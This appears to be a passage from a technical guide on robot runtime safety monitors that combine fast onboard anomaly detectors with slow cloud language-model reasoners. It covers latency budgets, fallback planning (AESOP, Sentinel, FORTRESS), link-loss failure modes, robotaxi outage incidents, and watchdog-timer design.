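An early alert is of little use if the robot keeps moving at full speed while it waits for the reasoner's answer. AESOP therefore starts planning for the reasoner's delay before the detector raises an alert. The engineer defines recovery regions where the robot would be safe, such as an alternative landing site. The planner uses model predictive control, which means that at each time step it plans the next T steps, carries out the first command and then plans again.

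Each plan contains a nominal path towards the goal and a recovery path to each region that the robot is keeping available. These paths have to meet three conditions:

- Every recovery path reaches its region within T steps and respects the robot's limits on motion and position.
- The first command is the same on all paths, so the robot can take its next step towards the goal and still reach the recovery regions.
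- The recovery paths share their commands for the first K steps, where K is the longest time the reasoner may take.

After an alert, the robot follows the shared part of the recovery paths, and the planner reduces K and T by one at each step. In simulation, this made the drone descend and slow down. When the answer arrives, the robot takes the branch to the region the reasoner chose, or resumes its journey if the scene is harmless. The delivery robot's regions might be a stop in front of the cement and a stop on a side path, so the shared part would be a slow approach to the point where the two routes divide.

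Sinha and colleagues prove that AESOP always keeps at least one recovery region reachable, and that the robot arrives in the chosen region within T + 1 steps of the alert. The proof assumes that:

- the planner can find a recovery path at the start;
- the robot moves exactly as the planner's model predicts;
- the robot can stay in each recovery region indefinitely;
- the reasoner answers within K steps.

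A wheeled robot can usually meet the third condition by stopping, but not if it is in a cycle lane. The second condition never holds exactly. In the hardware test, the planner's model left out the upward push of air on a drone near a surface, which disturbed the landing on the alternative site. The theorem doesn't cover whether the detector catches the hazard or the reasoner picks the right region, so a drone that lands where the reasoner sent it meets the guarantee even if the site is unsafe.

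In 500 simulated scenarios with a dangerous anomaly, AESOP reached the region the reasoner chose every time. A planner that kept recovery paths available but didn't allow for the reasoner's delay succeeded in 23% of scenarios, and one that looked for a path only after the answer arrived succeeded in 15%. AESOP's perfect score follows from the theorem, because the simulation met its assumptions. The 23% result is more informative because it shows that a recovery path available at the alert is often gone when the answer arrives.

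Sinha and colleagues set K to 1.5 s in their simulation, which is consistent with another group's report on GPT-4. But when they timed their own queries, even the faster GPT-3.5 took about twice as long on average.

### Choosing how long to wait

For the hardware test, they sent 500 queries to GPT-3.5 and recorded the response times. The distribution had two peaks and a few outliers, with a mean of 3.1 s. They set K at 4.3 s, the 95th percentile. Under the same conditions, about one query in twenty would therefore take longer than K, and the theorem would not apply to those queries. They leave handling these timeouts to future work.

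No answer in the flights took longer than the bound K, which the paper attributes largely to how rarely the drone called the model. But a few flights can't show that the bound is safe. If 5% of calls run over, the chance of at least one overrun doesn't pass 50% until the 14th call. For a safety function, the engineer should set K at a higher percentile of response time and still decide what the robot does when an answer doesn't arrive in time.

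The choice of test queries also affects K. *Fail Fast, or Ask* (2025) placed a quick language model in front of a slower reasoning model and found that the reasoning model's average latency rose, because the quick model answered the easy questions and passed on the harder ones. The same could happen on a robot whose detector passes on only unusual scenes. Sinha and colleagues took their test queries from a calibration set that contained both normal scenes and new objects. Their strict answer template should limit the effect, but an engineer should time the reasoner on scenes the detector has flagged.

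The drone's speed limit in the hardware test was 1 m/s, and its planner looked 10 s ahead. GPT-4 could not have served as the reasoner because its mean response time was 18.88 s, and the planner has to look further ahead than the time the reasoner takes to respond. The test shows that the system can run on a real drone, but not that it works at the speed of a delivery robot.

The delivery robot's 6 m view of the cement limits how long it can wait. Suppose its detector gives ten verdicts a second with a latency of 0.1 s and the brakes take 0.1 s to respond. The robot travels at most 0.45 m before it starts to slow down. It then holds a lower speed u until the answer arrives, and must still be able to stop 0.5 m before the cement. With K in seconds, the highest safe value of u comes from:

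u²/1.5 + (K − 1)u = 4.3

If the scene turns out to be harmless, the robot has lost K × (1.5 − u)/1.5 seconds, assuming it speeds up as quickly as it brakes.

| Longest time for an answer | Speed while waiting | Time lost if the scene is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2.8 s | 1.5 m/s (no need to slow down) | None |
| 4.3 s | 1.07 m/s | 1.2 s |
| 10 s | 0.46 m/s | 6.9 s |
| 25 s | 0.18 m/s | 22 s |

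With GPT-3.5's bound of 4.3 s, the robot only has to slow down by about a third, whereas the continuous monitor in the earlier example would need an answer within the 3.07 s deadline. If the reasoner may take 25 s, the robot might as well stop. The spread of response times matters as much as the mean. In one set of 88 measurements by Sotomi and colleagues, a remote language model took 20 s on average, but the times ranged from 6 to 51 s. A robot that allowed for the slowest answer would have to move at less than 0.1 m/s.

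### Sentinel runs both checks in parallel

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) describes Sentinel, which runs a fast check and a VLM throughout the task and stops the robot if either raises a warning. The fast check therefore doesn't decide when to call the VLM. Sentinel looks for two kinds of failure in the robot's policy. Erratic behaviour can knock things over, so it needs a fast response. A policy that steadily does the wrong thing, such as putting an object in the wrong place, leaves more time to respond.

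The fast check, STAC, compares a policy's successive predictions of its own actions. Many policies predict a sequence of actions, carry out the first few and then predict again, so successive predictions cover some of the same moments. If they disagree strongly, the policy is behaving erratically. A good policy may still pass an obstacle on the left in one sample and on the right in another, so STAC draws many samples at each step and compares their distributions. It adds up the differences over the run and warns when the total exceeds a threshold.

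Agia and colleagues set this threshold at the 95th percentile of the totals from successful runs, so a similar run has at most a 5% chance of triggering a false alarm.

The VLM receives the video so far, the task, the elapsed time and the time limit. It writes out its reasoning and ends with "ok" or "failure". GPT-4o took 14.0 s on average to reply. Zhou and colleagues later adapted this prompt for the VLMs they compared with their detector, RC-NF.

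| Test | Measure | STAC | VLM | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a box, simulated, mainly erratic failures | Failures detected | 99% | 77% | 100% |
| | False alarms | 6% | 9% | 13% |
| Two simulated tasks, mainly steady failures | Failures detected | 44% | – | 93% |
| Pushing a chair, real robot | Failures detected | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| | False alarms | 10% | 0% | 10% |

The two checks catch different failures, so together they miss fewer than either does alone. They also raise more false alarms, because a false alarm from either one stops the robot. The chair test had only 10 successful and 10 failed runs, so its 10% false-alarm rate comes from a single false alarm, and the true rate could be anywhere from 0.3% to 45%.

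The detection times reported for the chair test are probably too low. The VLM took 12.9 s on average to detect a failure, which is less than its mean reply time of 14.0 s, so the figure seems to exclude the wait for the reply. Agia and colleagues accept slow replies because steady failures rarely need urgent action, and *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) repeats this argument. It is reasonable for a robot that has put a cup in the wrong place, but not for one that is steadily driving towards wet cement. STAC would not flag that policy, and the VLM would have about 3 s to reply.

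AESOP's arrangement has the opposite effect on errors. A hazard leads to a fallback only if the detector flags it and the reasoner confirms it. If the two make errors independently, with recalls r₁ and r₂ and false-alarm rates f₁ and f₂, the combined rates are:

| Arrangement | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| The detector calls the reasoner (AESOP) | r₁r₂ | f₁f₂ |
| Either can stop the robot (Sentinel) | 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) | 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) |

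In a test using text descriptions of an air taxi's surroundings, GPT-4 recognised 89% of the dangerous anomalies and wrongly called for a fallback in 10% of the harmless ones. With Mistral as the fast detector, at 95% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate, AESOP's arrangement would have a recall of about 85% and a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. With MPNet instead, recall would fall to 61%. These estimates are rough because the rates come from different tests, but they show how much recall depends on the fast detector.

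### What later designs improve

*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes FORTRESS, a system that queries large models before an alert so that the robot doesn't have to wait for them afterwards. During normal operation, FORTRESS occasionally asks a VLM to identify safe places to stop or land, and stores their coordinates. A reasoning model also lists general kinds of danger, such as "near human". After an alert, an embedding model compares the description of each place with these dangers. The system treats a place as unsafe if its description is closer to one of the dangers than nearly all known safe descriptions are. A planner then finds a route that avoids the unsafe places.

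On descriptions from a legged robot in a room under construction, the best embedding model flagged 82% of the unsafe descriptions and 2% of the safe ones. The slower reasoning model o4-mini, queried at run time, flagged 100% of the unsafe descriptions but also 30% of the safe ones. The best embedding model is hard to choose in advance, because the one that did best on this robot did worst on both synthetic datasets. FORTRESS also assumes that another monitor raises the alert, and a stored stopping place may no longer be safe if people have moved into it.

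*Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) adapts AESOP to a small harbour vessel. After an alert, the software draws up to 15 short paths across open water on the camera image, and a VLM chooses one or tells the vessel to hold its position. AESOP doesn't cover failed calls, but here the vessel holds its position and notifies the operator if the call to the VLM times out or returns an invalid answer.

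The VLMs were scored on how well they described the hazard, its implications and a safe response in 40 harbour scenes. GPT-4.1 scored 0.83 out of 1 in 5.7 s, and GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting scored 0.87 in 59 s. These are 2025 models, but the small gain from ten times the delay is a reason to test the fast setting first. Choosing a specific path was harder than describing the danger. The best model picked a path that most human raters accepted in 68% of scenes, compared with 45% for always holding position.

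In the sea trial, a person raised the alerts and the VLM took about 30 s to answer. The five runs show that the vessel can follow the chosen path and hand over control, but they didn't test the fast detector and the reasoner together.

**Running both parts onboard.** *SafeGuard ASF* (2026), a safety system for a humanoid robot in industrial settings, processes 25 to 30 images a second on a Jetson Orin, while a separate reasoning module takes an average of 850 ms per decision. Such a system doesn't need a network to produce its answers, but the 850 ms is an average, so it can't be used as K. *ABot-N1* (2026) runs the fast and slow parts of a navigation system together on an AGX Orin with 64 GB of memory. The fast part steers at 10 Hz using the latest plan while the slow part works on the next. The developers had to replace a smaller Orin NX with the AGX Orin to fit both parts, and a safety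 monitor would need additional room.

A robot can also call the slower reasoner on a timer. The navigation robot in *IntentNav* (2026) calls its VLM when it comes within 0.5 m of a waypoint or after 5 s, whichever happens first. At its average speed of 0.27 m/s, the robot covers 0.5 m in 1.85 s and a decision takes 1.40 s, so the answer typically arrives in time. But at 0.46 m/s, one standard deviation above the average, the robot would cover that distance in 1.09 s, before a typical answer arrives.

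A timer would also help when the detector misses a hazard, because the reasoner would eventually check the scene. With IntentNav's mean VLM time of 1.28 s, the timer would have to call the model at least once every 1.79 s to protect the example robot from the cement. The reasoner would then be running most of the time, which loses much of the saving. A 5 s timer would still help with hazards that the robot can recognise from about 11 m away.

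STAC needs many action samples at every step, which is slow with a large policy. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) avoids this extra sampling by comparing only the actions that the policy has already generated. It also checks the policy's internal features and needs no recordings of failures. *Progress Probes P²* frames the monitoring problem as Sentinel does and could also serve as the fast detector. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a fast score like RC-NF's can trigger replanning or a return to an earlier position, but a policy that has misunderstood the scene needs slower reasoning.

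### When the detector misses the hazard

If the detector gives the cement a normal score, the robot never calls the reasoner and drives on at full speed. A better reasoner can't prevent this failure, so the engineer has to measure the detector's recall separately from the reasoner's.

Using image features instead of text descriptions avoids the misses that occur when an object detector leaves out the hazard. *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (2025) does this for a robot arm. It compares features of each camera image with those from normal runs and flags the image if even the nearest match is too far away. *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (2025) also locates the anomaly in the image, which could be used to direct the reasoner to that area. CLIP's results on new routes suggest that such detectors will raise many false alerts unless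 the record covers the places where the robot works. For AESOP, the variety of normal objects in the record mattered more than the number of examples, so adding a new street to the record helps more than adding another week of data from a street it already covers.

An engineer can also omit the detector and run the VLM continuously, as Runwal and colleagues propose. They argue that chaining a visual parser to a separate language model compounds the errors of both. But the VLM then has to meet the deadline and keep false alarms low by itself.

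### When the detector fires too often

With a threshold at the 95th percentile and ten checks a second, a robot in normal surroundings would exceed the threshold about 30 times a minute. Answering each alert separately at 3.1 s would take the reasoner 93 s per minute of operation, so it could never catch up. AESOP doesn't start a new call while one is running, so no queue builds up, but the robot would spend nearly all its time in its slow waiting mode. Alerts often cluster on successive images, which reduces the number of separate waits, but the threshold is still far too low for continuous use.

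The engineer can work backwards from an acceptable share of time:

Share of time spent waiting = alerts per minute × K / 60

To keep this below 5% with K = 4.3 s, the robot can raise at most 0.7 alerts a minute, or one in about 860 images. The threshold must therefore sit near the 99.9th percentile of the normal scores. Estimating such a high percentile takes thousands of varied normal scenes, and a higher threshold makes the detector more likely to miss anomalies. For the drone, Sinha and colleagues instead chose a threshold that caught at least 90% of the anomalies in their calibration set. An engineer who sets the threshold by the share of anomalies caught should check how many alerts it produces in an hour of ordinary driving.

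Harmless anomalies can also trigger the reasoner repeatedly. After the reasoner dismisses the brass band, the detector fires again because the band is still in view and still unlike anything in the record. This could cause five or more calls in 20 s. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the system could learn from the reasoner's assessment, for example by adding the dismissed scene to the record. But if the reasoner dismissed wet cement by mistake, the detector would treat the next patch as normal.

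While AESOP waits for the reasoner's answer, its algorithm doesn't act on new alerts, and the answer is based on the scene at the time of the first alert. If a cyclist falls in front of the robot while the reasoner is still processing an alert about the brass band, the answer may be "continue". The scanner still protects against a collision, but the detector should keep running to catch hazards that only the monitor can recognise, and a new kind of anomaly should cancel permission to resume.

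The reasoner can also make the result worse by overruling a correct alert. In surveillance video, *SlowFastVAD* (2025) pairs a detector that processes 1,655 frames a second with a VLM-based detector that processes 0.5. The slow detector scored higher on two of three datasets, but on the third it scored 74.5 and the fast one 91.3. An engineer should therefore count how many real hazards the reasoner dismisses. A detector that is very reliable for one hazard, such as a trained cement detector with few false alarms, should stop the robot without waiting for the reasoner to agree.

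## What goes wrong when a cloud monitor loses its link

If a cloud monitor sends a message only when it recognises a hazard, the robot receives nothing whether the pavement is clear or the connection has failed. If the link drops 10 m before the wet cement, the example robot drives into it.

Having the monitor send "normal" verdicts as well helps only if the software detects when they stop. An easy mistake is to store the latest verdict in a variable that the driving software reads as needed. After the connection fails, the variable still holds "normal", and the robot can drive for an hour on a verdict about a street it has left. A remote assistant can similarly mistake a frozen video picture for live video of an empty pavement.

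### How link loss appears to the robot

Link loss is any period when the robot cannot exchange messages with a remote monitor in time. It takes several forms, only some of which look like a broken connection.

| Form | What the robot receives | Why the software may not notice |
|---|---|---|
| Full disconnection | Nothing, and eventually an error | A monitor with no alarm to send is also silent |
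| Delay spike | Nothing for a while, then several verdicts at once | The verdicts have only just arrived, so they seem current |
| Replies about old images | Verdicts at the usual rate | Only the capture times show that the verdicts are old |
| Provider outage | Errors or nothing from the model, but a good network signal | A test of the network finds no fault |
| Rate limiting | Refusals for some requests | Verdicts still arrive, but less often |
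| One-way link | Messages from the server, although images no longer reach it, or nothing, although they do | One end of the connection seems to work normally |

The operating system can be slow to report a full disconnection. With Linux's default settings, a program that sends data over a dead connection may wait about 15 minutes for an error. The example robot would drive more than a kilometre in that time.

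During a 10 s delay spike, a robot that sends two images a second builds up 20 unanswered requests. When the link recovers, the first verdict to arrive describes the view from 15 m back. If it is "anomaly", the robot may stop for something it has already passed. If it is "normal" and the software treats it as current, the robot may carry on past something the monitor hasn't assessed yet.

A steady delay is harder to notice because verdicts keep arriving at regular intervals. It shows up in the verdict age, which is the time since the camera took the newest image for which the robot has a verdict. At a verdict age of 4 s, the example robot has moved 6 m since that image. If its front wheels are now touching the cement, the cement was only just recognisable in that image.

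A link can also stay up but be too slow to be useful. According to CBS News' *Ukraine says Starlink speeds restored as Elon Musk admits SpaceX throttled service* (2026), SpaceX deliberately slowed the satellite internet service that Ukraine's drone operations rely on, which disrupted front-line operations for more than a week. At 0.5 Mbit/s, a 300-kilobyte image takes 4.8 s to upload, so a delivery robot on such a link would stay connected but get every verdict on the cement too late.

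In a provider outage, the network works but the model doesn't respond. The robot has a strong signal and can reach other servers, so a program that checks the connection by contacting one of them doesn't detect the outage.

Rate limiting means the provider refuses requests above an agreed rate. A limit that is ample on an ordinary day may be far too low in an emergency. For example, 300 robots whose onboard detectors each call a cloud reasoner 0.7 times a minute, the most that the earlier example allowed, make 210 requests a minute in total. If a blackout makes every street look unfamiliar, and each robot calls again as soon as its 4.3 s wait is over, the total rises to nearly 4,200 a minute. A provider with a limit of 1,000 a minute would refuse about three-quarters of them.

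A link can also fail in only one direction. The uplink is often weaker because a robot's radio transmits with less power than a mobile mast. If the uplink fails, the robot may keep receiving heartbeats, which are regular "connected" messages, from a server that has had no new image for a minute. Heartbeats therefore don't prove that the monitor is working. If only the downlink fails, the server still receives images and returns verdicts, but they never reach the robot, and the provider's records show normal service.

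### What 99.9% uptime allows

Network and cloud providers usually describe reliability as uptime, the share of time a service works. Futurism quotes Starlink's claim of "more than 99.9 percent average uptime". A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes, so 99.9% uptime allows about 43 minutes of downtime. A fleet of 300 robots running continuously works 216,000 robot-hours a month and, at that uptime, would spend 216 of them without a monitor.

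Whether that is acceptable depends on how often a robot meets a hazard that only the monitor can recognise. If this happens once in 1,000 hours of driving, about one such hazard every five months would fall within those 216 hours, across the whole fleet. This estimate is too optimistic for several reasons.

**The length of each gap matters.** The monitor with two verdicts a second and a latency of 0.5 s normally needs at most 1.0 s to call for a stop. If the link fails just before a verdict arrives, the robot loses that verdict, waits for the gap to end and then needs up to another 1.0 s. The worst case is therefore 2.0 s plus the gap, so the 3.07 s deadline leaves room for a gap of about 1 s. If the month's 43 minutes of lost connection came as one-second gaps, well apart from each other, they would never make the robot stop too late for the cement. If they came as five-second gaps, the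 robot would travel 7.5 m during each one and have about 518 chances a month to stop too late.

**A cloud monitor needs several services to work at once.** Suppose the mobile connection along the robot's route works 99.5% of the time, the internet connection behind it 99.9% and the model 99.9%. If they fail independently, all three work 0.995 × 0.999 × 0.999 = 99.3% of the time. That leaves each robot without a monitor for about 5 hours a month, or 1,500 robot-hours for the fleet. A system like Avride's, which alerts a remote assistant, also needs the link for live video.

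Uptime is an average, so 99.9% over a year allows almost 9 hours of downtime, much of which can fall in one afternoon. An average over many customers also doesn't show that one robot loses its signal on the same street every day. The provider may count a reply that takes 10 s as uptime, although it is useless to the robot.

### When the hazard and the outage have the same cause

The estimate of one hazard every five months also assumes that hazards are no more common during an outage than at other times. That assumption fails when the same event or place both cuts the link and creates hazards. In a power cut, traffic lights go dark and people walk in the road, while Wi-Fi access points without backup power switch off and mobile masts run on batteries that last a limited time. A fire fills a street with smoke and hoses, and may burn through the street's cables. A crowd blocks the pavement,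 and its phones compete with the robot for radio capacity. In a basement car park, concrete blocks the signal, and the robot also faces darkness, ramps and standing water.

The effect on the monitor is easy to calculate. If the link is down for a share q of the time and hazards are k times as frequent during those periods, then:

Share of hazards during link loss = kq / (kq + 1 − q)

A cloud monitor can warn the robot of a hazard only if the link works and the model recognises the hazard. Its effective recall is therefore the model's recall multiplied by the share of hazards that occur while the link is up. The table uses an uptime of 99.9% and a model that recognises 90% of hazards.

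| How much more frequent hazards are during link loss | Share of hazards during link loss | Effective recall |
|---|---|---|
| No difference | 0.1% | 89.9% |
| 10 times | 1.0% | 89.1% |
| 100 times | 9.1% | 81.8% |
| 1,000 times | 50.0% | 45.0% |

With hazards 100 times as frequent, the fleet in the earlier example would meet about 22 a month without a monitor, instead of one every five months, even though the uptime is the same. An engineer can estimate k for a real fleet by reviewing onboard recordings and counting the hazards per hour with and without a link. The monitor's alarm log can't provide this number because it has no entries for periods without a link.

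A shared outage also affects every robot at once. If 300 robots lost their links independently for 0.1% of the time, an average of only 0.3 robots would be without a monitor at any moment, and one assistant could deal with each in turn. One 43-minute outage at the provider adds up to the same 216 robot-hours without a monitor, but it leaves all 300 robots unmonitored at the same time.

Heavy use by the fleet can also break the link, a problem that a test with one robot would not reveal. During US Navy tests with unmanned boats and flying drones in April 2025, Starlink struggled to keep up with the data needed to control several vehicles, according to a Navy safety report cited in NDTV's *Starlink Outage Hitting US Drone Tests Exposes Pentagon Dependence On SpaceX*.

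### Incidents with remote links and remote help

Several incidents in 2025 and 2026 show what happens when robots lose a remote service they depend on. These incidents involved control links or remote human help rather than VLM monitors, so they can't show how often a cloud monitor would miss a hazard.

The best documented case is the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025, when a substation fire knocked out traffic lights across about 30% of the city. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm. Waymo said, in a statement quoted in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but so many asked for confirmation at once that replies came late. The cars' sensors and driving software were still working, but for a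 car waiting at a junction, a late human reply has the same effect as a delay spike.

San Francisco's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that over 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled and that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. The 1,500 figure is probably a count of stops, because Waymo had more than 800 cars in the whole Bay Area, according to Jacobs's *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, which summarises a Fast Company investigation, gives nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or more.

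The network's contribution to the delays is less clear. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that poor connectivity kept cars stationary for longer, whereas Waymo attributes the delays to the backlog of requests. At a public hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to give the ratio of remote operators to cars or to say how long its cars had blocked traffic. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell how much each cause contributed.

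The cause of the other large robotaxi stoppage is in dispute. On 31 March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's cars halted in Wuhan, some in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan* (2026). Police blamed a "system malfunction". 凤凰网's commentary *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) states that the cars lost contact with the cloud platform, which triggered a rule to stop where they were. But NOWnews' *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照* cites Nikkei Asia and Reuters for a preliminary finding that Baidu's engineers had ordered moving cars to stop so they could collect data.

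If the first account is right, this incident is the one most like a fleet losing its cloud monitor. If the second is right, the link was working and carried a dangerous command. Baidu had still not published the cause in early September, when FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) described a partial restart in the suburbs.

The clearest case of a lost link is the global Starlink outage of August 2025, which left two dozen of the US Navy's unmanned boats adrift off California and halted the test for almost an hour. In *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon’s growing reliance on SpaceX*, Jeans (2026) bases this account on internal Navy documents and a person familiar with the matter. One outage stopped every boat, and it lasted longer than the 43 minutes of downtime that 99.9% uptime allows in a month.

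The weakest evidence concerns a humanoid robot at the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2026. NDTV's *Robot Malfunctions And Suffers 'Seizure' At China Conference, Operators Struggle to Stop* (2026) describes, from social media videos, how the robot fell on its back and thrashed its arms and legs while engineers tried to hold it down. Its remote-control connection had reportedly failed, but neither this account nor Pulse Nigeria's *Robot runs wild after remote failure at Beijing World Robot Conference* (2026) names a manufacturer or investigator who confirmed the failure. The fall itself could have caused the thrashing, for example if the balance software kept trying to step while the robot lay on the floor. The videos show that the people beside the robot had trouble switching it off, which would be a serious fault whatever started the movement.

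A local backup may also depend on the cloud. Petlibro, which makes automatic pet feeders, says its feeders store their schedules onboard and should keep working without a connection. During an outage in August 2026, many owners reported missed meals, according to TechSpot's *Petlibro outage left some smart feeders offline and pets missing scheduled meals* (2026). Owners also reported failures after the company had declared the service restored. The company was investigating these reports, and a feeder is far simpler than a robot, but the reports are a good reason to doubt an offline mode that nobody has tested with the network disconnected.

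### When stopping is dangerous

When a delivery robot loses its monitor on a quiet pavement, stopping is usually right because a stationary robot can do little harm there, but on a road crossing it may be the worst choice. The example robot needs 6 s to cross a road 9 m wide. If the link fails when the robot is 3 m from the starting kerb, it can finish crossing in 4 s or stand in the traffic until the link returns.

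In Wuhan, passengers sat in stationary cars while traffic passed on both sides. One passenger, quoted in HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？*, spent nearly two hours in the road before the car drove itself to the hard shoulder. Police reported no injuries, but NOWnews and 凤凰网 report rear-end collisions. Stopping can be dangerous on open water too. Taiwan News describes another Navy test in which a software fault stalled one drone boat and a second boat ran into it.

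A stopped robot can also endanger people who never come near it. According to SFCTA, a stalled Waymo in San Francisco delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others got in the way of firefighters heading to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. A delivery robot that halts in a doorway during a fire could block people trying to get out.

Cutting motor power is not a safe way to stop a legged robot. Suppose a humanoid's centre of mass is 0.9 m above the ground, and its joints lock mid-step when it is leaning 1° past its balance point. It would be leaning 45° about 1.4 s later. If its joints went limp, it might collapse sooner. The robot's balance controller has to keep running without the monitor, at least until the robot has put both feet down or lowered itself to the floor.

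Halting a robot arm may not make it safe, because it can still be holding a load or pressing on something. Many arms have brakes that hold the joints when the power goes off, but a suction gripper may drop what it is carrying. If an arm stops while pouring from a kettle, the water keeps flowing, and if it stops while pressing a person's hand against a table, the hand stays pinned unless someone can push the arm away or release its brakes.

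Stopping the whole fleet at once adds hazards. If each of 300 robots spends 4% of its time on crossings, an outage that stops them all will leave about 12 standing in the road. Stanford CIS notes that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others, so clearing the streets may have required moving particular cars first. Remote assistance that treats each car separately may handle such blockages badly. According to GSMinfo, Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University, says one Waymo stoppage takes about 20 minutes to resolve on average. At that rate, 300 robots would need 100 hours of staff time, or 10 hours for a team of ten.

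A long stop also drains the battery. Clark (2026) reports in *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* that Waymo cars ran out of battery in Fourth of July gridlock in 2026. The cause was traffic rather than a lost link, but a robot waiting out a long outage could also run out of battery, and then it couldn't move even after the link came back.

Whether waiting helps depends on why the link failed. After a provider outage, the connection will return without the robot having to move. But a robot that lost its signal on the ramp of a basement car park could wait there indefinitely. Reversing a few metres might restore the connection, but the robot would have to do that without the monitor. According to 凤凰网, a draft mandatory Chinese standard would require self-driving cars to cope using their own onboard systems when communication is unstable or remote assistance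 fails.

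## Deciding and testing what the robot does when verdicts are late or missing

A robot with a remote monitor should drive at full speed only while it has a recent "normal" verdict. When that verdict expires, software on the robot has to trigger a fallback without waiting for an outside message.

### When a verdict expires

A "normal" verdict is valid until the deadline calculated earlier, counted from image capture, not from the verdict's arrival. It covers only what the camera could see when it captured the image. In the worst case, the wet cement comes into view just afterwards, when the example robot is 6 m away, and the robot must start braking within 3.07 s of image capture.

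Suppose the robot sends two images a second and each verdict takes 2.0 s to come back. Just before a verdict arrives, the robot still depends on the one before it, so the verdict age peaks at 2.5 s. Each lost reply adds another sampling interval:

Peak verdict age = reply time + sampling interval × (1 + replies lost in a row)

One lost reply raises the peak to 3.0 s and two in a row raise it to 3.5 s, so the robot tolerates one loss, with only 0.07 s to spare, but not two. If the network loses 1% of replies independently, two in a row go missing about 0.7 times an hour, rising to about 17 times an hour at 5%. Real losses tend to cluster, which usually makes consecutive losses more frequent.

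Slowing to 1.0 m/s keeps each verdict valid for 5.07 s, so the robot can tolerate five lost replies in a row. At full speed, sending four images a second would raise the limit from one lost reply to three, but it would double the server's load, and a gap of more than a second between replies would still trigger the fallback.

Only a readable "normal" verdict should renew the robot's permission to drive at full speed. An "unclear" verdict, an answer the parser can't read, or a first "anomaly" that still needs confirmation should leave the permission's expiry time unchanged. The robot should act on even an old "anomaly" verdict, because the hazard may still be ahead, unless it can show that it has already passed the place in the image.

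### Timestamps, sequence numbers and the watchdog

The robot can measure a verdict's age using only its own clock, so the server's clock doesn't matter. It attaches the capture time and a sequence number to every image, the server copies both into its reply, and the robot subtracts the capture time from the current time. The software should use a clock that only counts forwards from start-up, since a correction to the time of day could make an old verdict look new.

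The sequence number shows whether a verdict is missing, repeated or out of order. If a "normal" verdict on image 41 arrives after an "anomaly" verdict on image 42, the robot should not treat the scene as clear.

Industrial safety networks use the same techniques. IEC 61784-3 (IEC, 2021) lists sequence numbers, timestamps and time limits among its remedies for communication errors. OPC Foundation's *5.3 Safety measures*, part of a specification for safety messages between machines, shows which measure detects which error. The examples in the table apply this mapping to a cloud monitor.

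| Error | Example with a cloud monitor | What detects it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | A verdict never arrives | Sequence number or time limit |
| Unacceptable delay | Every verdict arrives 4 s after capture | Time limit only |
| Repetition | The robot receives one "normal" verdict twice | Sequence number or time limit |
| Wrong order | An older verdict arrives after a newer one | Sequence number |
| Wrong address | The robot receives another robot's verdict | Sender's identity code |
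| Corruption | Changed bits alter the verdict | Data integrity check |

The robot can't detect a steady delay from sequence numbers, because the verdicts still arrive in order and none are missing. It also needs a time limit.

A watchdog timer enforces that limit by counting down and triggering the fallback when it reaches zero. It has to run on the robot, separately from the program that handles verdicts, so that it still works if that program freezes. Each new "normal" verdict resets the countdown to 3.07 s minus the verdict's age, so a verdict that arrives 2.0 s after capture sets it to 1.07 s.

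Restarting the countdown at the full 3.07 s whenever a verdict arrives is an easy mistake. The robot could then drive for 5.07 s after taking the image and cover 7.6 m before braking, although the cement may begin at 6 m.

Heartbeats must not reset the watchdog, because they don't prove that the model is working. They can still help the robot choose what to do next. If heartbeats continue but verdicts stop, the model has probably failed and moving the robot won't help. If both stop, moving a few metres might restore the link.

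### Choosing what the robot does next

A "normal" verdict covers a stretch of pavement as well as a period of time. The robot can use 5.5 m beyond the point where it took the image, after the margin is subtracted. At full speed, the robot has driven 4.6 m of that by the time the verdict expires, and it needs the remaining 0.9 m to stop. Slowing down at this point is not enough unless another monitor on the robot can recognise the hazard.

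| Response | What must run on the robot | When it is suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to an onboard specialist | The specialist, already running, and its camera | The likely hazards are ones it can recognise |
| Slow down | Sensors that recognise the hazards from a shorter distance | The lower speed leaves enough room to stop |
| Finish a short manoeuvre, then stop | Position tracking, steering, obstacle detection and a stored stopping place | Stopping at once would be more dangerous |
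| Stop at once | The watchdog, the brakes and any controller needed for balance or holding a load | The robot can stand there safely |

The specialist should run all the time, not just when the link fails. If it took 10 s to load after a failure, the example robot would travel 15 m at full speed without a monitor. Running it continuously uses some memory and power, but the robot has a current verdict when the cloud verdict expires.

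The right speed depends on what the local sensors can recognise. Suppose the specialist recognises wet cement from only 1 m away, gives ten verdicts a second and has a latency of 0.1 s. The formula for the highest safe speed then gives about 0.85 m/s. With only a laser scanner, the robot would have no safe speed near wet cement.

Slowing down early can give the link more time to recover. For stationary hazards such as cement, if the robot starts braking to 0.5 m/s when the latest verdict is 2.6 s old, it doesn't have to begin its final stop until the verdict is about 4.7 s old. But the robot then slows down for every lost reply, which would happen about 70 times an hour at a 1% loss rate.

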